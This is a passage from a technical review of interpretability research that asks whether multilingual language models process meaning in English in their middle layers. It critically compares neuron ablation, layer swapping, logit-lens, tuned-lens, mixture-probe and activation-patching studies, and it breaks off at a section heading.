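One result is hard to square with the idea that the models reason in English. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the German neurons in Vicuna's middle-layer attention, accuracy on the knowledge test fell by 23.0 points in English but by only 0.4 in German. If Vicuna used this attention to work through German questions in English, accuracy in German should have fallen too. In the other nine combinations of model and language, accuracy fell by at least three points in the language whose neurons were switched off, so the German result may be due to chance or an error in the table.

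The results for Mistral support the argument less than those for Vicuna. On the reading test, switching off the middle-layer neurons in Mistral lowered scores by 3.9 points in English and 8.6 points in the other languages. By the standard Zhao and colleagues apply to the early layers, Mistral's middle layers also contain language-specific neurons that matter for reading.

The mathematics test weakens the inference further. Switching off random neurons in Mistral's middle layers lowered the English score by 6.8 points, nearly as much as the 7.8 points lost with the selected neurons. In the other languages, scores fell by 2.3 points with the random neurons and 7.9 with the selected ones. Subtracting the random effect leaves a drop of 1.0 point in English and 5.6 in the other languages, so the damage specific to the selected neurons is mainly outside English. This correction is uncertain because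 the results list the same English score against every language, which suggests that there was only one random set, and another set might have done less harm. In Vicuna, the English score fell by only 2.0 points with the random neurons, compared with 13.2 with the selected ones, so the selected neurons there clearly matter for English.

A more direct test would switch off middle-layer neurons that matter only for English. If the model reasons in English, its French and Chinese answers should get worse along with its English ones. If it reasons with shared concepts, mostly its English answers should get worse. Zhao and colleagues experimented on neurons selected for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, but not English.

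### Where the boundaries came from

Zhao and colleagues set the boundaries between stages by switching off Chinese neurons in different numbers of layers and testing reading in Chinese and English. They chose the boundaries at which this lowered Chinese performance most while preserving English performance, the same contrast the index measures.

| Chinese neurons switched off in | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, Chinese | Mistral, English | Mistral, Chinese |
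|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 layers | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| First 6 layers | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −9.4 |
| First 8 layers | +0.2 | −10.6 | −3.8 | −11.7 |
| Last 2 layers | +0.9 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Last 3 layers | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Last 4 layers | −2.8 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.4 |

In Vicuna, almost the whole effect on Chinese appears when the seventh and eighth layers are added to the group of early layers whose neurons are turned off. The choice of layers matters even more at the end of the model, where the differences are small. Turning off neurons in the last four layers reduced Vicuna's performance more in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if those layers were a generation stage.

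The Chinese reading result is therefore not an independent test of the boundaries, but the German and Spanish results are. Excluding Chinese lowers the index for the early layers from 6.9 to about 4.9 in Vicuna and from 6.4 to about 5.2 in Mistral, but these layers still look much more important for other languages than for English. Zhao and colleagues also used the same boundaries for the other three tasks rather than tuning them to each result.

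Zhao and colleagues also controlled for the neurons that a language shares with English, because if these did general reasoning, the losses in other languages might have nothing to do with language. In the Mistral mathematics test described earlier, which left middle-layer attention on, the non-English average fell by 8.0 points. It still fell by 6.1 points when the shared neurons were also left on, so about three quarters of the loss came from neurons that English does not share. The shared neurons can't be essential for reasoning either, since English did just as well without them.

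This is a good control for the neurons it covers, but it doesn't cover the middle-layer attention neurons that the argument for English reasoning depends on.

The overlap between languages doesn't fill this gap. Zhao and colleagues describe the overlap with English as relatively limited, using the measure

$$\mathrm{overlap}(x,y) = \frac{|N_x \cap N_y|}{|N_y|}$$

where $N_x$ is the set of neurons selected for language $x$. The result depends on which language is in the denominator. If English had 1,000 neurons and French 200, and they shared 100, the overlap would be 10% of the English set but half of the French one. They also report overlap separately for attention and feed-forward blocks but not for groups of layers, so the figures don't show how many of the middle-layer neurons serve English as well.

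### Neurons that move a state from one language toward another

Unlike PLND, the method in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* uses the direction in which a neuron moves a state. It is designed to find neurons that carry out the two conversions in the staged account. Type 1 neurons move a state from the input language into a shared space, and type 2 neurons move it from there to the output language.

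To find them for Japanese, the researchers ran 1,000 Japanese sentences and their English translations through a model and recorded the state at the last token in every layer. The average of the Japanese states is the Japanese centre of that layer. The average of the Japanese and English states together serves as the centre of the shared space, which builds in the assumption that this space leans toward English. Each neuron's score is the average, over the sentences, of

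$$\cos(h + A + a v,\; C) - \cos(h + A,\; C)$$

where $h$ is the state that enters the layer, $A$ is what attention adds, $a$ is the neuron's activation, $v$ is its row of the output matrix and $C$ is the target centre. The activation here includes both the gate value and the number that multiplies it.

In two dimensions, suppose the state after attention is (1, 1) and the centre lies in the direction (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.71. A neuron that adds (0.2, −0.3) changes the state to (1.2, 0.7) and raises the similarity to 0.86, so it scores about 0.16 on this sentence.

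The researchers searched for type 1 neurons in layers 1 to 20 and for type 2 neurons in layers 21 to 32, and took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type. Type 1 neurons were mainly in the first and middle layers, and type 2 neurons were mostly in the last layer. Because the researchers looked for each type only in its own range of layers, these positions can't confirm the order of the stages. The effects of turning the neurons off are more informative.

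#### Switching off type 1 neurons

In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation normally have more similar representations than two unrelated sentences do. Switching off the type 1 neurons sharply reduced this difference, but switching off random neurons from the same layers barely reduced it.

The models also answered factual questions less well. The table covers questions on which the intact model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.5.

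| Model | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, intact | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, type 1 off | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, intact | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, type 1 off | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Turning off random neurons lowered these scores by 0.04 at most, so the selected neurons clearly matter. But the scores fell most in Dutch and Italian, which should need the least transfer. According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Dutch and Italian states are close to English ones even in the early layers, and stay fairly close when the type 1 neurons are off. Japanese and Korean states start much further from English ones, yet their scores fell less.

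In Llama-3-8B, the intervention seems to have broken the model more generally. The average state at layer 20 was nearly unrelated to the original, with a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.06. Switching off the type 1 neurons of a different language did about as much damage. On MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test, the intact model scored 20% in Japanese, 21% in Korean and 27% in French. Without the type 1 neurons, it scored zero in all 14 subjects in each language. Guessing alone would get some answers right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. In open-ended writing, it produced gibberish in every language tested.

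The scoring method may explain why. A centre is an average over many sentences, so it keeps what they have in common, including any large component that appears in all text. A neuron that supplies this component would move states toward the centre in every language without converting anything. Hanna and colleagues' warning about unusually active neurons applies here. The Dutch and Italian type 1 sets in Llama-3-8B share about 860 of their 1,000 neurons, and the Japanese and Korean sets share about 675. The researchers attribute this overlap to all languages moving toward the same shared space. Either explanation is possible, and scores on English questions would help to decide between them, but the study tested only other languages.

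Mistral-7B is a better test because the damage was milder. Its average states at layer 20 had a similarity of 0.83 to 0.88 with the originals, and its Japanese and Korean writing stayed mostly intact but became more repetitive. Even so, its MMLU-ProX score fell from 17.5% to 7.2% in Japanese, from 15.9% to 4.5% in Korean and from 24.6% to 14.8% in French. This is reasonable evidence that the neurons help with tasks in these languages, but it doesn't show that they help by moving states toward English.

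#### Switching off type 2 neurons

Type 2 neurons are much more specific to a language. In Llama-3-8B, switching off the Japanese ones reduced the similarity between the final Japanese states and the originals to 0.39. Switching off the Korean ones reduced it to 0.52, and the Italian and Dutch ones only to 0.74 and 0.78. The pattern was the same in Mistral-7B but the effects were smaller, with similarities of 0.75 for the Japanese neurons and 0.91 to 0.98 for the others.

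The examples of generated text are clearer evidence. With its type 2 neurons off, Llama-3-8B was asked in Japanese to write an email apologising for a missed deadline, and wrote it in English. Mistral-7B did the same with an Italian request for an email to a seller about damaged goods. Both emails kept the requested content but were in the wrong language, as the account predicts when only the generation stage fails. Zhao and colleagues' summarisation test produced no comparable result.

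How often this happens is unclear. The researchers judged 50 texts per language by hand and used machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, which they do not speak well. Many of Llama-3-8B's other texts were gibberish. The replacement language was also not always English. Aya Expanse-8B answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese. So the late neurons help set the output language, but the content that reaches them need not be in English.

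### Combining layers from different points in training

If the middle layers do a separate job, they should work between early and late layers from another version of the model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that Bandarkar and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a language and another on reasoning. They combined the first and last layers of the language copy with the middle layers of the reasoning copy, and the combined model reasoned better in that language. The Qwen3 experiment described earlier swapped middle layers in a similar way.

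Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, used layer swapping to find when each part of a model becomes useful during training. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers on nine languages, with English as half of the text, and saved a copy every 185 million tokens until it had processed about 37 billion. They tested each copy on translating single words after five examples, using 100 concepts in 72 combinations of source and target language. The final model got 32.1% right. EuroLLM 1.7B, a model of similar size trained on about a hundred times as much text, got 61.1%.

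They divided the model into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), an intermediate block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). To test the intermediate block from an early stage of training, they placed it between the bottom and top blocks of the final model, without further training. If this hybrid translates well, the early intermediate block could already do its share of the translation, even if the rest of the early model could not yet make use of it.

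After about 11 billion training tokens, the original model first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. The hybrid reached 90% of the final model's accuracy when its intermediate block was taken at 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, and 98% when the block was taken at 25 billion. Körner and colleagues conclude that the shared processing had largely formed well before it was visible in the model's own translations.

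In the opposite exchange, putting the final model's intermediate block into an early model without the final bottom block did not improve translation, whereas every combination that included the final bottom block did. The final intermediate block therefore seems to need input in a form that only a more fully trained bottom block provides. This fits the idea that the bottom layers convert words into something the middle layers can use.

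It is less clear that the intermediate block is special. When Körner and colleagues combined an early *top* block with the final bottom and intermediate blocks, the hybrid did just as well during the first half of training and only slightly worse afterwards. Blocks from the same training run may be largely compatible no matter where the model is divided. Swapping six layers that span two of the supposed stages would test this, because the three-stage account gives no reason to expect that hybrid to work as well.

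Körner and colleagues chose the blocks partly to match the three stages of Zhao and colleagues, but they have doubts about the match. With the logit lens, the candidate words in all nine languages stay close together through the bottom and intermediate blocks and separate only in the top one. The swaps also suggest that the bottom and intermediate blocks develop at the same time. These results look more like two stages than three. The researchers suggest that translating a word only requires converting it into a shared space and back out, and that mathematics problems might show a more distinct middle stage.

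When the model doesn't know a translation, it often copies the source word instead. The first three layers strongly influence whether it does so, an effect that MWork leaves out. When Körner and colleagues halved one group of attention weights in these layers, exact copies fell from 2,203 to 964, while translation accuracy dropped by less than four points. Doubling the same weights almost tripled copying. Layers that the staged account reserves for understanding the input can therefore also affect whether the output is in the right language.

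## Is the language of the middle layers English?

Even if the early layers convert a French question into another form, the experiments on separate layers don't show whether that form is English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that it is close to English. They studied sentences that models wrote freely, whereas Wendler and colleagues had used prompts with one obvious next word. The developers of the four models they used list different numbers of main training languages: one for Gemma-2-27B (English), five for Mixtral-8x22B, eight for Llama-3.1-70B and 23 for Aya-23-35B.

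### English for nouns and verbs

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued the French sentence "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the") with words about a calm lake and the sun. The logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in earlier layers, before the model output the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil". It showed no English equivalents for "du" or "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared in the lens several tokens before the model wrote the verb "kweken", so the model may select some words in advance.

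To measure how common this is, Schut and colleagues had each model generate 720 sentences. For every word, they gave GPT-4o a list of the English words the lens had decoded and asked it to grade the closest match from 1 to 5. They counted the word as routed through English if the match scored at least 4, the grade for a close synonym.

| Share of words routed through English | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
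|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |

Gemma-2 had the highest share overall (71% for Mandarin) and Aya-23 the lowest (41%). This ranking fits the idea that models with more varied training rely less on English, but that idea doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama-3.1 in French and German, which are main training languages of both. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may route more words through English, though Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and a lower share.

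Nouns and verbs often passed through English. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Llama-3.1 and Aya-23. The form of a French article depends on the gender of a French noun, so a model can't choose the article from the English alone. It would make sense for the model to choose such words within the output language.

The percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. The researchers searched only for English words, so the 55% figure for Llama-3.1 doesn't show that English was more common than, for example, German in the middle layers when the model wrote Dutch. A long list of decoded words can also contain a match by accident. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o, "how" has a grade of 4 as a match for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). Matching each word against the list from an unrelated sentence would show how often accidental matches occur. Some words, such as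 the Dutch "water", are also spelled the same in English, and Schut and colleagues mark these separately in their results.

### Steering with English vectors

The lens can't show whether the model uses the English-like form, so Schut and colleagues also changed the model's states. They took the average state for sentences about a topic, such as animals, and subtracted the average for contrasting sentences. They added this difference to the state while the model wrote, along with a second vector that pushed the output toward the intended language. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't get stuck repeating words.

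Schut and colleagues computed the topic vectors from sentences in each of the five languages, using 72 target words. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if all languages shared the concept space equally, vectors from every language should work equally well.

That doesn't follow if some vectors are better estimates of the concept than others. The vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they were mostly alike. Suppose that each is the sum of a shared concept part of length 1 and a part that depends on the language, with all parts at right angles. If the second part has length 0.3 for English and 0.6 for French, the similarity between the two vectors is

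$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}\,\sqrt{1+0.6^2}} \approx 0.82$$

The English vector then has a similarity of 0.96 to the concept and the French one 0.86, so the English vector would steer better even though the concept itself is language-neutral. Tokenisation could cause such a difference. In Llama-3.1, the English target words take 1.4 tokens on average and the French, German and Dutch ones take 2.0 to 2.1, which may blur the vectors for those languages.

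The result is better evidence against separate routes, for the same reason that Wu, Yu and colleagues' sentiment steering is. English had a smaller advantage, or none, in that steering.

In a third experiment, Schut and colleagues blended the states from two versions of a question about a capital city:

$$h = \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

With the blended state, the model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages. This suggests that both states contain the same fact in a compatible form, and that changing $\alpha$ mainly changes the language part. All four models were most likely to answer in English. That preference need not come from the middle layers, because the last layers could also favour English when the state gives a mixed signal about the language.

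### Three probes for one state

Schut and colleagues' main evidence about the latent language comes from the logit lens. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether other probes find the same language in the same states, comparing three probes in up to 12 models and 27 languages. Each probe takes a state $h$ from one layer and assigns a probability to every candidate language.

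When the possible answers were known in advance, Bayazit and colleagues added up the logit-lens probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer in a given language. For ordinary text, they generated short continuations from the decoded middle-layer states and used a classifier to identify the language of each continuation.

The tuned lens corrects the state before applying the output matrix. Its formula, as given in *LatentLens* (2026), is

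$$\hat{h} = h + Wh + b$$

where each layer has its own matrix $W$ and vector $b$. Training adjusts these so that the word probabilities computed from $\hat{h}$ come as close as possible to those of the final layer. The model itself doesn't change. Bayazit and colleagues trained their corrections on web text with equal amounts from 27 languages.

The third probe doesn't use the vocabulary at all. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, proposed fitting a Gaussian mixture to the model's states. They ran text in several languages through a model and described the states for each language as a cloud with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$. For a new state, the probability of language $\ell$ is

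$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\tilde{h};\,\mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_m \mathcal{N}(\tilde{h};\,\mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a normal distribution. The vector $\tilde{h}$ is a shortened version of $h$, which keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation between states.

Bayazit and colleagues applied all three probes to 882 exam questions in ten languages, none of them English. In the second half of the layers, the logit lens gave English more weight than the other two probes did. The tuned lens and the mixture both favoured the language of the question. The logit lens and the mixture differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B, especially between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers.

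The mixture classified some states as English. In Aya-23-8B, the share of questions for which English was the most probable language rose sharply in some layers and then fell again. In Llama-2-7B, the states sometimes resembled English and sometimes another language that was not the question's.

### How one vector can be both English and French

These readings can all be correct as measurements, because each probe uses a different part of the state. Adding a third direction to the earlier flower example shows this. Suppose a model reading French is about to write "fleur", and a middle-layer state is (1, 0, 2). As before, the first number stands for the concept and the second for the output language, which later layers will make positive for French. The third is a trace of the input language, positive for French and negative for English. The output vectors are the earlier ones with a zero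 added, (0.9, −0.4, 0) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "fleur", so the third direction doesn't affect the choice of word.

| Probe | Calculation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | "flower" scores 0.9, "fleur" 0.6 | English |
| Tuned lens, which has learned to add 0.4 times the third number to the second | The state becomes (1, 0.8, 2), so "flower" scores 0.58 and "fleur" 1.24 | French |
| Mixture, with centres at (0, 0, 2) for French and (0, 0, −2) for English | The squared distance is 1 to the French centre and 17 to the English one | French |

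With a variance of 1 in every direction, the mixture gives odds of $e^{(17-1)/2}$, or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the state belonging to the French cluster, even though the most probable word in the logit lens is English.

None of this shows that the model uses either language at that layer. A later layer could read the concept without using the French trace, or it could use the trace to choose "fleur". To find out, a researcher would have to change one of the three numbers and see what the model writes.

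### How each probe can mislead

Training fits the output matrix to the final layer's states, so it may suit earlier states poorly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does, and this bias can persist until the end of the network. If the lens favours common English words, part of the English signal could come from the lens. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole signal, because *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also finds an English default in the middle layers using activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens.

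Shared tokens can also inflate the result for English. In the tests with known answers, Bayazit and colleagues kept words whose English and foreign versions begin with the same token, so the probability of that token counts toward both languages.

The tuned lens has nearly the opposite weakness. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so a perfect tuned lens would show French at every layer of a model that is about to write French. In the flower example, the lens moved the state toward "fleur" before the model had done so. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens may therefore partly replace the language of the middle layers with that of the final answer. Its French reading shows that the state contains enough information to predict a French answer, but that information could be stored alongside an English word.

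Each cluster in the mixture is labelled with the language the model was reading when it produced those states, whatever form the states take. If a model converted every French sentence into English but kept a small, consistent trace of French, the mixture could still assign the states to French. Martins and Dunn's finding that sentence vectors lie closest to the centre of their own language has the same limitation.

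The clusters may also reflect features that go with a language, such as its script or how the tokeniser splits its words. Shani and Basirat tested nine languages in two small multilingual models, mGPT and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, and found only weak signs of a dominant language. Most tokens in the middle layers fell into the cluster of their own language. Misplaced tokens fell into the Hindi cluster more often than the English one. In one of the models, the mixture put 18.6% of Arabic tokens in the Hindi cluster and 3.4% in the English one. These models are unlikely to use Hindi as an internal language, and Shani and Basirat suggest that the punctuation of Hindi text or the mix of training data may explain the result.

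Bayazit and colleagues found similar patterns for questions about science, social science and the humanities, so the mixture's results don't seem to depend on subject. This comparison can't rule out an effect of script, because Hindi questions use the Hindi script in every subject.

The step that shortens the vectors can cause a different error. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined the mixture in 21 models. In some of them, almost all the variation between states lies in two directions, and most of the information about language lies in the directions that the method discards. The table compares the mixture with a measure of how often a token's five nearest neighbours in the full space come from other languages. The last column gives the average accuracy in other languages after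 training on a task in English.

| Model | Tokens that fit another language's cluster better | Directions kept | Neighbour overlap (0 to 1) | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 2 | 0.63 | 67% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 79% | 2 | 0.40 | 60% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 3% | 1,702 | 0.44 | 55% |
| OPT-6.7B | 3% | 3,477 | 0.15 | 41% |

Measured by the mixture, XGLM's languages are as separate as those of OPT, a model trained mostly on English text. Yet XGLM has slightly higher neighbour overlap than BLOOM and transfers what it learns in English to other languages much better than OPT does. The 90% for Qwen3 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the test used ten languages and random assignment would put 90% of tokens in the wrong cluster. The mixture would produce the same figure if the two directions it kept contained no information about language.

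The flower example can reproduce this error. If the variance in each of the first two directions rose to 150, the French trace would account for about 1.6% of the total variance. A method that keeps 98% of the variance would drop the trace, and French and English would appear equally likely. Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% rule, which could explain some of the mixing between languages that they found in early layers.

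### Does the English signal depend on the model?

Using the same probe to compare models avoids some of these problems, because a fixed bias in the probe should affect all the models similarly. Bayazit and colleagues did this with the logit lens on 16,146 word-translation prompts in nine languages. English was never the source or target language, but it was still a candidate for the latent language.

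In Llama-2-7B, English words kept a fairly high probability across the layers. This English signal was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, a newer multilingual model, where the target language also became dominant in earlier layers. The models with weaker English signals scored higher on a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, with 28% for Llama-2, 40% for Aya-23 and 53% for Apertus. The models also differ in vocabulary, training method and amount of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language mix in their training data. But it does show that later models don't all have as strong an English signal as Llama-2.

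Apertus had a low English signal, but the language of the question didn't always dominate. When the mixture assigned Apertus's states to another language, that language was almost never English. In the late layers, a single unrelated language could receive more probability than the language of the question. Apertus may have a shared space in which the clusters overlap so much that the most probable label means little.

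In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English text, the result depended heavily on the probe. The mixture probe separated the languages clearly in nearly every layer, as the idea of separate routes would predict, while the logit lens showed a bias toward English. The two probes agreed on the main language in fewer than half of cases at every stage of training from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, and they agreed even less in Apertus. Instruction tuning, which often uses mostly English examples, did not consistently raise the English signal in either probe.

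Further training can replace English with another language in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues examined Chinese Llama, whose developers added Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text and instructions. When the model received instructions in various non-English languages, most of the tokens decoded from its middle layers were Chinese. They concluded from this count that Chinese had become the model's main language.

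The count has the same weakness as their original count for English. An automatic detector can also identify a single Chinese character more easily than a fragment of a French or German word, and the count treated the detector's uncertain cases as non-words. Still, the shift from English to Chinese is hard to explain by a permanent preference for English in the architecture or the lens. The shift also agrees with the Chinese signal that Wu, Yu and colleagues found in Baichuan-2.

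### Can translation quality reveal a pivot?

Other evidence doesn't require assigning a language to any single state. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) measured alignment, the similarity between the vectors of translated sentences, for each pair of 44 languages. They reasoned that if a model translates Czech into Thai through English, its success should depend more on how well Czech aligns with English and English with Thai than on how well Czech aligns with Thai.

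They tested models with 12 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families, and predicted translation quality from a weighted sum of the three alignments:

$$\alpha\,A(\text{source, English}) + \beta\,A(\text{English, target}) + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,A(\text{source, target})$$

Predictions of translation quality were best when the direct alignment had a weight of zero or close to it. In the base version of Qwen3-14B, the two English alignments alone correlated at 0.91 with translation quality. Al Ali and colleagues take this as new evidence that models use English as a pivot.

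For seven pairs of closely related languages, the result reversed, and the direct alignment received 84% to 88% of the weight. This suggests that the models don't go through English when a direct route is easy. That conclusion is much less certain, because this part of the study covered only 14 translation directions and such languages share many tokens.

The main result can also be explained without a pivot, because a language's alignment with English may simply measure how well the model knows that language. Translating from Czech to Thai requires knowing both languages well, and each one's alignment with English would estimate how well the model knows it. In Qwen3-14B, languages that aligned well with English also tended to align well with the other languages, so alignment with English is partly a general measure of quality. A causal test would disturb the English-like part of the state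 while the model translates from Czech to Thai and check whether the translation gets worse.

### Which of the four versions survive?

The claim that models hold the answer as English words has some support from Llama-2 and from the nouns and verbs in Schut and colleagues' sentences, but it fits poorly as a general account. In Llama-3.1-70B, 45% of words showed no close English match at any point, as did 59% of words for Mandarin in Aya-23. The lens may have missed some English, but a complete English draft of each sentence should be easier to find and should include prepositions and articles.

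English-leaning concepts are a better explanation for models trained mostly on English. They account for the English words in the lens, the similarity between topic vectors, and the information about other languages that remains in the same states. None of these studies ran the test with the two meanings of "spring", which would distinguish this explanation from the first.

The dominant-language version covers more models, because it also predicts the weak English signal in Apertus and the Chinese signal in Chinese Llama. It is less useful for a model with no clearly dominant language, where it predicts only that the lens results will be unclear. It also doesn't specify how much of one language a model must be trained on before that language shows up in the middle layers.

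Strictly separate routes remain the least plausible version, even though the mixture finds clear language clusters in some models. Dumas and colleagues' patching results count against them, as does the fact that English topic vectors worked in French and Mandarin sentences. A weaker form may still be right for articles and prepositions, which seem to depend more on the language the model is writing in than on a shared concept.

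## When does the model settle what to say and in which language?

Probes of the middle layers describe the model's hidden states. Researchers can also change the content and the language separately and record the first layer at which each change affects the output. The three-stage account predicts that the model settles the content in the middle layers and that the output language takes effect only near the end.

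### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. To trace how it reaches the answer, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and all later ones, which lets researchers draw a graph of how features influence one another on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the transcoder, they then changed the features in the real model to see whether its answers changed as expected from the graph.

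The graphs contain separate features for the operation ("opposite"), the word it applies to ("small") and the language. Of the 27 features that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. The researchers replaced the operation, word and language features in turn.

| Features replaced | Where they are active | What the model then wrote |
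|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" with "synonym" | Middle layers, at the last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" with "hot" | Early layers, at the word "small" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| One language with another | First few layers, at the last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which would not happen if each language had a strictly separate route. However, the "synonym" features had to be set to six times their normal activation, so the swap shows that the model can use them in all three languages, but not that it does so at normal activation.

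The language features are active early but have their main effect late, when they help features such as "say 'large' in Chinese" determine the output word. The model therefore keeps the prompt's language alongside the concept, rather than discarding it and recovering it at the end.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers use genuinely multilingual features but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" affect the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one. Suppose these features add 2.0 to the score of "large" and 1.2 to the score of "grand", and a feature for French contexts subtracts 1.5 from "large" and adds 1.0 to "grand". In a French prompt, "grand" wins by 2.2 to 0.5. With no language feature active, "large" wins by 2.0 to 1.2, so for an English prompt the French feature only has to stay off. The graph shows roughly this arrangement.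 English can be the default in this sense even if the concept of largeness isn't specific to any language.

To test whether languages share features beyond simple prompts, the researchers recorded which features were active in paragraphs and in their translations. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared the result with the same figure for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase over the smaller model was especially large for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

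These circuits come from prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. The step from "opposite" to "large" seems to depend on how features change attention, so the graph misses part of the computation it is meant to explain.

### Copying a good translation into a bad one

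Qian and Scherrer's *Language Defaults Before Content* times the two decisions more precisely, in models whose layers anyone can inspect. The researchers looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, may translate a sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. Each prompt contains five example translations and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the model's state at that colon from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time and only while the model produced its first token. The model generated the rest of the translation normally, although later tokens could still draw on the altered position.

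An improvement could come from the sentence's content or from something that all good runs share, such as the target language. To tell these apart, they compared four donors. The table covers 980 cases across the six pairs of directions in which the good run translates into English and the bad run into another language. The gains are in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, in this case the English one.

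| Donor | What goes into the bad run | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the good translation of the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | The state from the good translation of another sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | The average state of all good runs, rescaled to normal length | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference | The bad run's own state, plus the average good state minus the average bad one | 6.7 | 29.4 |

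Before layer 15, none of the donors had much effect. At layer 16 they all had about the same effect, and 68% to 94% of the outputs were in English, depending on the pair. A state from an unrelated sentence works as well as a matched one, so the switch to English can't depend on the donor sentence's content. The difference donor works too, which suggests that a single direction in the residual stream is enough to cause the switch.

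To find when the model settles what to say, Qian and Scherrer used seven other pairs in which both runs translate into the same language, so the output language can't switch. At layer 16, the matched donor scored only 0.4 points above the shuffled one. At layer 17, the gap was more than 4 points, with the matched donor improving the translations by 1.8 points and the shuffled one making them worse by 2.4.

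Reading comprehension gave a clearer result. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly in one language but wrongly in another, and copied the state at the end of the prompt. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 26% and 24%, about chance.

What the patch transfers at layer 17 is less clear. The model answers these questions with a letter from A to D, so the matched donor may supply only the letter. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also accepts images, which letter appeared inside a given shape. Copying the last-token state at layers 23 to 29 made the model answer with the letter at the donor's location in its own image. From layer 30, the same operation almost always made it answer with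 the donor's letter. A patch can therefore transfer the answer itself or, at earlier layers, the information needed to find it, and Qian and Scherrer's accuracy scores don't distinguish the two.

The timing also applies only to the last token. In Haiku, features for "small" are active in the early layers at that word's position. Gemma may likewise have computed much of a sentence's meaning at earlier positions and well before layer 17, where that meaning begins to affect its output. Qian and Scherrer make the same point about their method, which shows what information is available at the last position but not where the model computed it.

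### A specific language at layer 24

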